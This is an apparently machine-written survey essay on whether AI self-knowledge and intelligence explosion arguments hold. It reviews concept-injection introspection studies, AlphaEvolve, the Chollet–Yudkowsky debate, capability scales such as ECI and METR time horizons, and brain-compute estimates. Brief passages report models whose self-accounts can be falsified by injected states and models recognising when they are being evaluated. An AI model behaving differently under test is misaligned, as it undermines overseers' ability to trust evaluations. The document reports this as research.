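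In another experiment, Lindsey made it look as if the model had written the word "bread" where it made no sense. When asked about the word, the model normally called it an accident. If he had also injected the pattern for bread into the model's earlier activations, the model called the word intentional. Its account of its intentions therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, and he could make that account false by altering the state.

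Other researchers have reproduced the basic effect in models whose weights are public. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used 821 concepts and found that models often reported that a concept had been injected but could not say which one. When Qwen3-235B named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Under strong injection at one layer, it also reported in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, but it reported injections more often than that, so a general tendency to say yes does not explain the whole effect. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes another replication in Qwen-32B and signals of the effect in larger models.

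Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether the reports concern internal states. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, but its activations were not altered. Two open models that reproduced Lindsey's result often reported an injection in these trials too. Even when the models were given a separate answer for a manipulated prompt, they could not reliably distinguish one from an injection. The models may therefore be reporting only that something is unusual. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used. They conclude that existing tests fail to establish introspection, not that models lack it.

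*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) offers evidence that the effect has some internal structure. In Gemma3-27B, a Google model with public weights, the researchers found that some components respond to the injected pattern and suppress others that otherwise produce the answer "no". Detecting the pattern and naming it rely on largely separate mechanisms. Before the later training that turns it into an assistant, the model reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there had been one. Removing an internal direction associated with refusing requests increased detection about sixfold.

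| Study | Model | Reported an injection | Reported and named it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | At least 20% | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | Up to 53.9% | Up to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | Up to 31.7% | Up to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma3-27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
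| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma3-27B without the refusal direction | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The layers, strengths and scoring rules differ, so the table cannot be used to rank the models. The fourth column matters most for self-improvement. Its best figure is below one in four, and a designer gains little from an alarm that signals a fault but usually cannot identify it. The two rows for Gemma also show that self-reports can improve a great deal without any new training in machine design.

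### Workspaces and test recognition

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic report a broader kind of self-access in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026. Global workspace theory holds that the brain processes most information locally, and that people can report and reason flexibly only about the small part available to many processes at once. The researchers used a tool they call the Jacobian lens to look for the representations that Claude is ready to put into words, which they named the J-space. In Anthropic's example, when "France" is active there, the model can use it to recall the capital, the currency or the continent. When the researchers prevented Claude from using its J-space, it still spoke fluently and interacted normally but lost what Anthropic calls its higher-order cognitive functions.

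This result comes closer to showing a functional requirement than anything in the injection tests, because removing the J-space takes away abilities that research needs. The experiment shows that a model reasons better when many of its parts can use the same information, which is the access consciousness that Good's argument already assumes. It does not show that the information has to be about the model itself, since the example used information about France rather than about Claude.

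Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, assess the finding from a neuroscience perspective, and Anthropic's researchers extended their report partly in response to the pair's questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the result does not show whether Claude has subjective experience.

Researchers have also measured one kind of situational knowledge, evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one OpenAI training run. We can't tell from two measurements whether the rise was steady or sudden. Recognising a test does not give a model any knowledge of how to build a better model.

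### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, improved part of the training process for Gemini, the family of models it uses, by a method that does not use self-knowledge. People give it a program and an automatic test that scores the program. Gemini models propose changes, the system runs each changed version, and the highest scorers become the starting points for further proposals. One of the programs was a kernel used in training Gemini. A kernel is a small routine that performs a basic calculation on AI chips. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication, which, according to Google DeepMind, made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

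The Gemini models may have had some information about themselves, but AlphaEvolve's procedure did not depend on it. AlphaEvolve could have improved a kernel from a competitor's system in the same way, with the same kind of test. The models did not need to know that the faster code would help train their successors.

Defenders of the threshold can reply that this is not yet the recursive self-improvement they mean. People chose the problem and wrote the test, and the gain was small. If each round cut training time by another 1%, halving it would take 69 rounds. Zhang and colleagues classify nearly all current systems as weak self-improvers, which get better at tasks within a fixed framework but do not improve how they improve. AlphaEvolve therefore shows only that AI can contribute to one round of improvement without self-knowledge. It does not show whether a long series of rounds could continue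 this way without people.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a July 2026 survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu rank the signals a system can use to judge whether a change is an improvement. Formal verifiers, such as programs that check mathematical proofs, are at the top, and a model's unaided assessment of itself is at the bottom. They observe that the self-improvement researchers have demonstrated is stronger where the signal ranks higher. Their findings suggest that self-improvement depends more on reliable outside checks than on a system's assessment of itself.

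One study in their survey shows why. Nine language models revised literary translations in seven language pairs. The revisions mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, with smaller and less consistent gains in faithfulness to the original. The models moved the text towards their own style instead of correcting the draft's errors. A better self-model might help with this, but a bilingual editor would also help.

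The ranking comes from comparing many different papers, not from a controlled experiment. One person checked how the papers were classified, and Chen and colleagues can see only the internal work that the leading companies publish. Even so, the ranking counts against the idea that introspection is the main thing missing.

### What the "self" refers to

How much self-knowledge a system needs depends on what counts as part of the system. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. There are at least three plausible answers: a set of weights, an agent with its tools, or a whole company.

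If the self is a set of weights, the term "self-improvement" is misleading, because training usually leaves the old weights unchanged and produces a new set. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) accordingly describes an AI system that creates "another, better AI system". In the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, compares the new system to a child. He adds that each generation might revise the definition of "better", so later systems could differ greatly from the first. The old system most needs to understand how training produces a good successor, and facts about itself are useful only where the successor will resemble it.

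An agent consists of a model and what Chen and colleagues call its harness, which includes its instructions, tools, memory and the code that determines what happens next. Most of the harness is text that the agent can read and edit. If the harness counts as the self, the agent can get much of the self-knowledge it needs for self-improvement by reading files. But an agent could know its harness perfectly and still be unable to report any of its model's activations.

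If the "self" in self-improvement is whatever carries out the whole process, today it is the company. *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, in the Hindustan Times, lists the work that AI would have to take over, including the theory of AI, programming, the engineering of large computer systems, the search for new training data, and safety checks. An AI might also have to negotiate for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has yet digitised. A company's extensive knowledge about its models is spread across test results, training logs and the memories of its staff. If AI replaced the staff one job at a time, that knowledge could remain spread across many systems and files, and no single model would need to have all of it.

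The choice also affects whether self-improvement counts as already happening. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity distinguishes weak from strong recursion. Weak recursion occurs when a technology is an important input to its own further development. An AI company that uses its models to write training code meets that description now, though its human staff supply much of the judgement. It would be false to say that a set of weights acting alone is already improving itself in this way.

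Salvaggio doubts that a closed loop can keep improving. He compares it to a microphone picking up the sound of its own loudspeaker, because agents with the same training tend to converge on the same ideas. This is a serious worry if the system improving itself is one model running as thousands of copies, but less so if it is a company, which can bring in new data, experiments and people. The microphone comparison does not show how quickly ideas would converge, and the damage caused by training a model on its own output is better evidence that some closed loops deteriorate.

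### Threshold or gradual aid

Self-evaluation is the form of self-knowledge most likely to help with self-improvement. Salvaggio describes a study in which researchers gave AI agents questions from unpublished papers and asked the papers' human authors to grade the results. The agents handled the engineering but kept following approaches that had clearly failed. The study covers only two cases, but an agent that recognised failure sooner would save time and computing power. Even a modest improvement in this ability should help a little, so we expect gradual gains. The agent also doesn't need introspection for this, because a second agent could read its experimental logs and tell it to stop.

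If self-improvement instead requires a minimum level of self-knowledge, then, with everything else held the same, systems below that level would stall quickly and systems above it would continue to improve. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes interventions that change how well one model detects injections, and researchers could use these to test for a threshold. They could give the altered and unaltered versions the same programming and research tasks, confirm that both start with similar skill, and compare how long each keeps improving. None of the studies discussed here made that comparison.

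Current evidence does not show that self-improvement requires a threshold level of self-knowledge. A system's ability to detect its own errors plausibly helps by degrees, but it is still unclear whether its reports about its own activations help at all. A forecaster who wants to know how far a self-improvement loop can run would learn more from finding out which parts of AI research have reliable tests of success that are easy to run.

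## Whether intelligence is a quantity that can explode

The argument for an intelligence explosion needs a quantity that grows, as the number of neutrons does in a nuclear bomb, and it takes that quantity to be intelligence. Physicists can count neutrons, whereas Chalmers assumes that some measure gives every system, human or machine, an intelligence value. He calls this a simplifying assumption and accepts that someone might reject it.

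The writer Kevin Kelly rejects the idea that intelligence is a single quantity. In a passage that The New Atlantis quotes, he argues that if intelligence had one dimension, we could rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla in ascending order, and that science has no evidence of such a ranking. The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* applies a similar view to machines. It argues that a very capable AI system may still fail at something that looks obvious, so one silly mistake does not disprove its general intelligence, and that a high score on an IQ test does not prove the system has abilities beyond the test.

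This objection doesn't apply to Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, because such a machine is better than any person at every intellectual activity. Similarly, an athlete who wins all ten events of a decathlon is the best decathlete under any scoring system, though if she wins only six, the result depends on the points table. Her margin of victory depends on the points table even if she wins all ten. The objection therefore still applies to the argument for an explosion, which is about how far ahead machines will get.

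### Chollet's case and Yudkowsky's replies

François Chollet, who created the neural-network software library Keras, made a wider case in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017) quotes much of the essay and answers it passage by passage.

Chollet holds that general intelligence does not exist. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats random guessing across all possible problems. In his view, an octopus is good at the problem of being an octopus, just as a human is good at the problem of being human. Yudkowsky replies that the theorem gives full weight to worlds without any pattern, and we do not live in one. He illustrates this with a coin that may be biased. Someone who always gives heads a 73% chance does very well if that is the coin's bias and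 badly otherwise. Someone who uses Laplace's rule of succession, and has seen *M* heads and *N* tails, gives heads a chance of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2). That is 50% before the first toss and 5/6 after four heads in a row. After a couple of hundred tosses, this person does about as well as the first on the 73% coin, and also does well on a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. Someone who notices that heads, tails, tails keeps repeating does better still, because Laplace's rule only approaches a one-in-three chance of heads on every toss.

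Yudkowsky is right that some methods are more general than others in a world with patterns, which is why humans, unlike octopuses, have walked on the Moon. But he claims only an "informal ordering". The coin example ranks the pattern-spotter above Laplace's rule but doesn't measure the difference between them.

Chollet also argues that a mind depends on its body, upbringing and culture. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive a few days, and children who grow up in the wild never learn to speak. He concludes that nobody can raise intelligence indefinitely by tuning the brain alone, just as nobody can raise a factory's output by speeding up one conveyor belt. Yudkowsky answers that human vision fails to develop without light in childhood only because evolution could count on light being there. He argues that engineers can find designs that evolution could not, and that a mind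 may need some experience but not decades of it. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero surpassed all human Go players after three days of playing against itself, without studying any human games.

AlphaGo Zero is a good counterexample to the claim that skill has to come from a culture, but it is a weak guide to research. It could play as many games as it needed because a short program can apply the rules of Go and determine who has won. No such program can determine whether a new idea about training AI will work, so someone has to use computing power to test it.

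If power grew in proportion to intelligence, Chollet continues, people with extremely high IQs would take over the world, and they do not. Yudkowsky replies that Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's or ten thousand times faster, and that a scientist who had studied only the cleverest chimpanzees could not have inferred that no human would reach the Moon. His reply is correct, but it also weakens the case for an explosion. The differences in intelligence between people are too small to show whether extra intelligence achieves a little or a lot, which is a problem for Chalmers's example of Turing.

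Chollet's most important point is that no single human brain has designed an intelligence greater than its own. If people manage it, billions of them will have contributed over many generations, with the help of books, computers and mathematics. He therefore expects no single AI to do it alone either. Yudkowsky objects that this would follow only if no single agent could get much further on a problem than all of civilisation, and Deep Blue showed that one can in chess. Kasparov also beat thousands of players who pooled their ideas online, so a large group of brains may be little more capable than one.

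In chess, one good mind can take in the whole problem, but AI research also needs experiments, equipment and many kinds of expertise. Chollet's point therefore raises the threshold for an intelligence explosion. The most intelligent human could not alone have built a machine slightly more intelligent than themselves, so that machine would have to outperform a whole research field of thousands of people, perhaps by running as thousands of copies.

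Finally, Chollet says that self-improvement is nothing new. Science produces better tools for doing science, yet he thinks it has progressed linearly because removing one obstacle exposes another. In a later interview, *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he accepts that people can speed up any problem-solving process but still expects a new bottleneck each time. MIRI replies that world GDP has grown exponentially. Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster, a shortage of computing power might limit the gain to a factor of 50, which would still be enormous.

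Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent scientific progress has been linear, and he blames human bureaucracy. But Chollet measures progress by the importance of discoveries (physics did about as well from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950), while Yudkowsky cites GDP, which measures progress in money. The same century can look linear by one measure and exponential by the other, and neither man explains why his measure is the right one for AI.

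### Walsh and the fast-thinking dog

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh expected superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years. He doubted only that their intelligence would grow exponentially, and he assumed for the sake of argument that intelligence can be measured.

Supporters of the singularity often mention that silicon is much faster than brain tissue. Walsh replies that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. He uses the dog to lower expectations of machine intelligence, but he took it from Vinge, who wanted readers to expect more than very fast people. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running at high speed, from "strong superhumanity", a mind that is better rather than faster. He admitted that it was hard to say what the strong kind would be like, and used the dog to show how deep the difference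 might go.

The example of a sped-up dog is a good reply to anyone who expects faster chips alone to produce superintelligence, but it works poorly against the idea of a fast machine that can already do AI research. Extra time doesn't help a dog with chess, because a dog cannot play at all, but it helps a competent engineer a great deal. A machine as good as that engineer and a hundred times faster would do a century's thinking in a year, although its experiments might take as long as ever. "A hundred times faster" also has an exact meaning, whereas nobody knows what "a hundred times better" means, so we cannot yet measure the more important kind of superhumanity that Vinge describes.

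Walsh asks why human intelligence should be a tipping point when it is only one part of a spectrum that includes cockroaches and mice. The human level may matter because people currently design AI systems, and a machine that matches them can take over that work. But Walsh is right that people, and even the first machine to surpass them, may not be intelligent enough to start an intelligence explosion.

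He argues that being good at a task differs from being good at getting better at it, and he considers this one of his strongest arguments. Neural networks learned to recognise speech, but this did not improve their learning method, which people had to improve. The example is dated, since AlphaEvolve has improved part of the training process for the models it uses, but the distinction is still important. A company could double its model's scores in law and medicine without developing the next model any faster.

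Intelligence may also have limits. Besides physical ones such as the speed of light, Walsh mentions Dunbar's number, a limit of 100 to 250 stable relationships in human social groups, which researchers inferred from primate brain sizes. He sees no reason to think people are close to a limit on intelligence, but little reason to think any limit is far above them. Some computing problems get harder so quickly as they get larger that even exponentially faster machines cannot keep up, and no algorithm can solve others at all. These problems need not stop a self-improvement loop, because a designer only has to find a better design, not the best one. Walsh accepts that AI often uses heuristics, shortcuts that work well in practice on problems that are intractable in the worst case.

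Walsh also argues that returns may diminish. Like Chalmers, he describes a series in which each gain is half the size of the one before, so the total never passes a fixed limit.

### What "exponential" requires of a scale

Whether a series of gains like Walsh's fades or explodes depends on how we measure it. Suppose an AI system succeeds at half of its tasks and each new generation fails half as often as the last. The success rate goes from 50% to 75%, 87.5% and 93.75%. Each gain is half the one before, and the rate can never exceed 100%. But for the same systems, the average number of tasks per failure goes from 2 to 4, 8 and 16, which is exponential growth without a limit.

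Exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Walsh treats this as one of two mathematical "quibbles" and simply assumes an "appropriate and reasonable scale". His other quibble is that an exponential curve such as 2ᵗ never reaches infinity at a finite time, whereas a true mathematical singularity, as in 1/(1 − *t*), does. Chollet's more recent view also depends on the choice of scale. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes him comparing gains in intelligence to making a ball rounder, which soon becomes a marginal improvement. But the remaining bumps could halve in size with every generation, and whether that improvement is marginal depends on what the ball is used for.

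Lewis, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, uses temperature to explain what kind of scale different claims about capability require. To say one model is better than another, we need only an order. To say progress is speeding up, we need equal intervals, so that each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius means the same rise in temperature. To say one model is twice as capable as another, we also need a true zero. Two degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one degree, because zero Celsius is only the freezing point of water.

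Test scores have a zero and equal steps, but they measure only performance on the test. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 in mathematics is probably better at it than someone who scores 4, but is not 50% better. A small gain may also matter more at one end of the scale than the other. Lewis suggests that an autopilot may be useless until it is almost perfectly reliable, whereas a system that makes even a few scientific breakthroughs would already be valuable.

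### How the ECI and the time horizon work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines many benchmarks into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the statistical model behind it:

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model *m*, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and α_b is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α_b is 1, a model one unit more capable scores 73%, and a model two units more capable scores 88%. Ho and colleagues searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best matched 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.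 Because many models were scored on some of the same benchmarks, the researchers could compare even models that had no benchmark in common.

The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. If we add the same number to every capability and difficulty, the predicted scores stay the same. Epoch set the ECI scale by choosing to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. On the paper's original scale, GPT-5 has 2.65 points and the best models gain 0.55 a year, which is 21% of GPT-5's score. On the ECI, a year's gain of 15 points is only 10% of GPT-5's score. Both percentages depend on where the zero was placed, so neither measures how fast AI is improving. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) uses a similar scale to compare AI prices and likewise describes its zero and unit as arbitrary.

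Epoch says that, in theory, a rise in score from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis objects that these intervals are equal only because the researchers assumed a particular S-shaped curve for every benchmark. He says a straight line with flat ends fits the data about as well. He accepts that using that line would hardly change the overall picture. He is more worried that people keep designing new benchmarks to separate the latest models, so the instrument changes along with what it measures.

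Ho and colleagues admit that the index, like any single number, cannot fully capture a model's abilities. Claude models, for example, did better on a coding benchmark than their overall scores predicted, and worse on one that involves images. A specialised model may get a low ECI despite being excellent in its own field, and developers can train models to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose results are hard to check.

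METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a different measure, the time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then give the same tasks to a model. They fit a curve of the same shape as Epoch's:

P(success) = σ(α(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task and *h* is the model's time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of success. A two-hour horizon therefore means that the model completes half of the tasks that take people two hours, not that it works for two hours.

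METR's tasks do not represent intellectual work in general, and its researchers found that horizons vary greatly with the field and the group of people timed. Lewis reports that, on tasks from METR's code, METR's engineers were about ten times faster than the people it had timed. If METR had timed people who were half as fast, every horizon would have been twice as long, but the doubling time would have been the same.

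The time horizon does not solve the scale problem, because an hour of human work is not a unit of ability, even though hours have a true zero. Lewis notes that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. If minutes measured capability, that update would have been a greater advance than all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. He suggests that the time people need for tasks rises exponentially as the tasks get harder for them, so steady progress in the difficulty of tasks AI can do appears as exponential growth in hours. He admits that the numbers are equally consistent with hours being a direct measure of capability.

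### One year's progress on both scales

According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best ECI score has recently risen linearly, by about 15 points a year. When Epoch launched the index, it gave a rule of thumb that 5 points correspond to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. A year's progress is therefore about three doublings, or a factor of 8. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula in which the horizon is proportional to e^(3.69C), and their yearly gain of 0.55 in C gives a factor of about 7.6.

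Suppose that the best model today has an ECI of 150 and a time horizon of two hours, and that both trends continue:

| Year | ECI | Points gained | Time horizon | Hours gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | – | 2 hours | – |
| 1 | 165 | 15 | 16 hours | 14 |
| 2 | 180 | 15 | 128 hours | 112 |
| 3 | 195 | 15 | 1,024 hours | 896 |

The same test results can look like steady progress in the ECI columns and like an explosion in hours. The conversion between the two scales is approximate. In the data that Ho and colleagues used, capability explained about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, and the relationship might not hold for much stronger models.

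Some facts are the same on either scale, such as which model is better and when a model first manages a 100-hour task. In the table, this happens during the second year. But a forecaster who drew a straight line through the first two horizons, 2 and 16 hours, would expect it only at the end of the seventh year.

An acceleration in benchmark scores is harder to interpret. Epoch reports that growth in the best ECI score accelerated by 90% in April 2024 and growth in METR's measure by 40% that October, around the time that companies began to release reasoning models. Lewis suspects that the choice of tests explains part of the acceleration, because researchers also began to use more benchmarks for mathematics, coding and reasoning, where the new models were strongest. He calls his evidence far from conclusive.

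### One ability that feeds back on itself

A defender of the intelligence-explosion argument can give up the concept of general intelligence. Yudkowsky tells Chollet that he can call the gap between people and octopuses whatever he likes if he does not want to call it an intelligence gap. The self-improvement loop requires only the ability to do AI research, and it could accelerate even if nobody can say whether a parrot is more intelligent than a squirrel.

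This version of the argument can be stated in units such as months and computing power. Suppose researchers take twelve months to halve the computing power needed to train a model to a given test score. Each halving lets the same computers do twice as much training. If better AI then helps them achieve the next halving in nine months and the one after that in less than seven, the process is accelerating in calendar time, however intelligence is measured. Whether gains would speed up in this way is a separate question, and Thorstad argues that the usual assumptions about growth lack support.

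This supports the feedback loop but doesn't show that it would lead to superintelligence. Lewis points out that if a new model can match an older one with a tenth of the computing power, giving it the full amount does not make it ten times as capable. Superintelligence also means far surpassing people at practically everything, so the defender still has to show that AI systems that get better at AI research would also get better at medicine, law and negotiation. There is some evidence for this, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which is why a single index fits the scores. But companies train today's models to be good at many things, and a system improved only for research might be much less versatile.

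AI research requires a mixture of abilities, including writing code, choosing experiments and recognising when an idea has failed, so Chollet's bottlenecks could appear inside the self-improvement loop. A rising score on coding benchmarks would then be a poor measure of how fast the whole loop runs. Because of Walsh's distinction between doing a task and improving at it, defenders of the argument have to measure how much sooner the next improvement arrives when AI does some of the work.

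General benchmarks may be a poor substitute for that measurement. In September 2026, the futurist Ramez Naam used Epoch's rule of thumb to estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol should succeed at 80% of tasks that take people about four hours. In OpenAI's own data on real research tasks, its models reached 80% without human help only on tasks of about 15 minutes. OpenAI's tasks differ from METR's, so the gap does not show that either measurement is wrong. But someone who used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to judge how well these models do research on their own could have overestimated them considerably.

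## Comparing computers with brains and evolution

Premise 1 of Chalmers's argument, that human-level AI will exist before long, rests on biology, as do many predictions of when such AI will arrive. Intelligence has no agreed unit, but forecasters can estimate how many operations a brain performs each second, then extend the trend in computer speed to find the year when computers will match it. Others have compared the pace of technology with that of evolution, or have treated the short biological step from ape to human as a sign of how much a slightly better machine could do.

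### Estimates of the brain's computing power

The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the computing power needed to match the brain by starting with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs do a similar job. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec (1998) reasons that about a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each signalling edges or movement in its own patch of the image about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to produce one such signal, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or a billion (10⁹), instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 10¹⁴ instructions per second. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec predicted that cheap machines would have this much power in the 2020s.

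The multiplication by 100,000 is the weak step. Moravec had earlier scaled up the same retina figure by the number of neurons and got 10¹³, a tenth as much, according to *Robot Predictions Evolution*, an account of how his forecasts changed. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2020), who studied the question for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, finds in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* that the multiplier could be anything from 10³ to 10⁶, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. The retina also does more than Moravec allowed for, such as anticipating movement and adapting to the light. Neural networks that predict the firing of its cells use 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations per second, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure for the retina, though they may use far more than the job requires.

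Kurzweil instead counted synapses, the connections through which one neuron passes signals to another. In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. *The Singularity Is Near* gives a similar figure, 10¹⁶, but only for a simulation that reproduces what each region of the brain does. According to the book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, a simulation that also captured the important details of every neuron and connection would need about 10¹⁹.

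Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Of the several methods he considers, he gives the most weight to one that also counts synapses but assumes that they are idle most of the time. It starts from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. On the estimates he finds most plausible, a neuron fires once every one to ten seconds, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second. He allows 1 to 100 operations for each signal's effect on the receiving neuron, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He thinks the same range plausibly covers learning, but he is much less sure of that.

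| Estimate | Assumption about synapses | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, from the retina | None directly; brain tissue does as much computing per unit of volume as the retina | 10¹⁴ |
| Kurzweil, from connections | 1,000 per neuron, each performing 200 calculations every second | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Kurzweil, detailed simulation | 1,000 per neuron, each handling 100 signals a second at 1,000 calculations per signal | 10¹⁹ |
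| Carlsmith, from signals | 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron, each carrying 0.1 to 1 signals a second at 1 to 100 operations per signal | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |

The totals differ so much because nobody knows how much of a neuron's behaviour matters for what the brain can do. Carlsmith mentions a detailed model of a single neuron that could imply 10²¹ operations per second for the whole brain, while noise and redundancy among neurons might allow a total below 10¹³. Better instruments may not settle this soon. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which two researchers applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor. They could observe and alter every part of it, but the methods did not give them a meaningful description of how it processes information.

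Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is required at under 10%. The supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, could already perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2020. If his range is right, something other than a lack of raw speed prevented people from building a machine with human abilities that year.

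### Vinge's hardware forecast

Vinge's forecast that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030 relied on the same kind of comparison. In August 1992, the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. Vinge reports that a minority of the participants thought the largest computers then were within a factor of 1,000 of the human brain's computing power. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believe, which might leave the computers short by a factor of as much as 10 billion. The majority agreed with Moravec's estimate that computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain.

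If computing power doubles every 18 months, a tenfold gain takes 3.3 doublings, or about five years. A shortfall of three orders of magnitude would have disappeared by about 2007, and a shortfall of ten would last until about 2042. The two minorities differed by seven orders of magnitude, or about 35 years. Moravec's range of ten to forty years was almost as wide, since it corresponds to a shortfall of two to eight orders of magnitude.

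Vinge's forecast spans a range of only 25 years, so it is more confident than the workshop's estimates justify. He did consider a hardware shortfall of ten orders of magnitude, but said that there might then never be a Singularity. The size of the shortfall does not imply this, because a steady trend would have closed the gap about twelve years after his latest date. His conclusion depends on his separate assumption that hardware would level off unless machines took over the design work.

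The doubling time is uncertain too. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, notes that Moore's law first specified a doubling every year, which an Intel executive later changed to 18 months and Moore to two years. Closing a gap of seven orders of magnitude takes 23 years with a one-year doubling time and 46 years with a two-year doubling time.

Kurzweil's dates look less sensitive to ignorance about the brain, because he assumed that the growth rate itself rises. His appendix fits a formula to twentieth-century machines, in which $1,000 buys 10ˣ calculations per second in the year *Y*, where

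x = 6 × 3.4^((*Y* − 1900)/100) − 11

Kurzweil's formula gives 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 in 2023, which he took as the year when that sum would buy the equivalent of one brain. If the brain needs a thousand times as much, 10¹⁹, the formula delays the date by only eight or nine years. But actual hardware fell behind the formula. Carlsmith's example from 2020 is a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 and performed up to 10¹⁴ operations per second. That is 10¹³ for $1,000, about a hundredth of what the formula gives for that year. This chip may not have been the best value available, and Kurzweil's "calculations" are not exactly the operations that chip makers count, but these differences probably don't account for a factor of a hundred.

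All these dates concern hardware that could run a brain-like system if one existed. Vinge expected many false starts in developing the software, and Moravec and Kurzweil also made arguments about it. In machine learning, part of the difficulty can be measured in computation, because developers have to train a system before they can run it. Carlsmith cites ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify one picture but took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as many, to train.

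### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, therefore estimated the cost of training. Her 2020 report asks when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She took several quantities from biology as guesses at how much computing the training would need, and called them anchors:

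- **A human lifetime.** A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second for about 30 years, or a billion seconds, performs 10²⁴ in total.
- **A network like the brain.** Developers train a neural network that needs about as much computing per second as a brain does. The cost depends on how long the network has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. If each lesson takes a year instead of a second, the same number of lessons costs about 30 million times as much.
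- **The genome.** The network has about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has units of information.
- **Evolution.** Training repeats all the computing that animals' nervous systems have done since they first evolved. The total is well over 10⁴⁰, almost all of it by tiny worms called nematodes.

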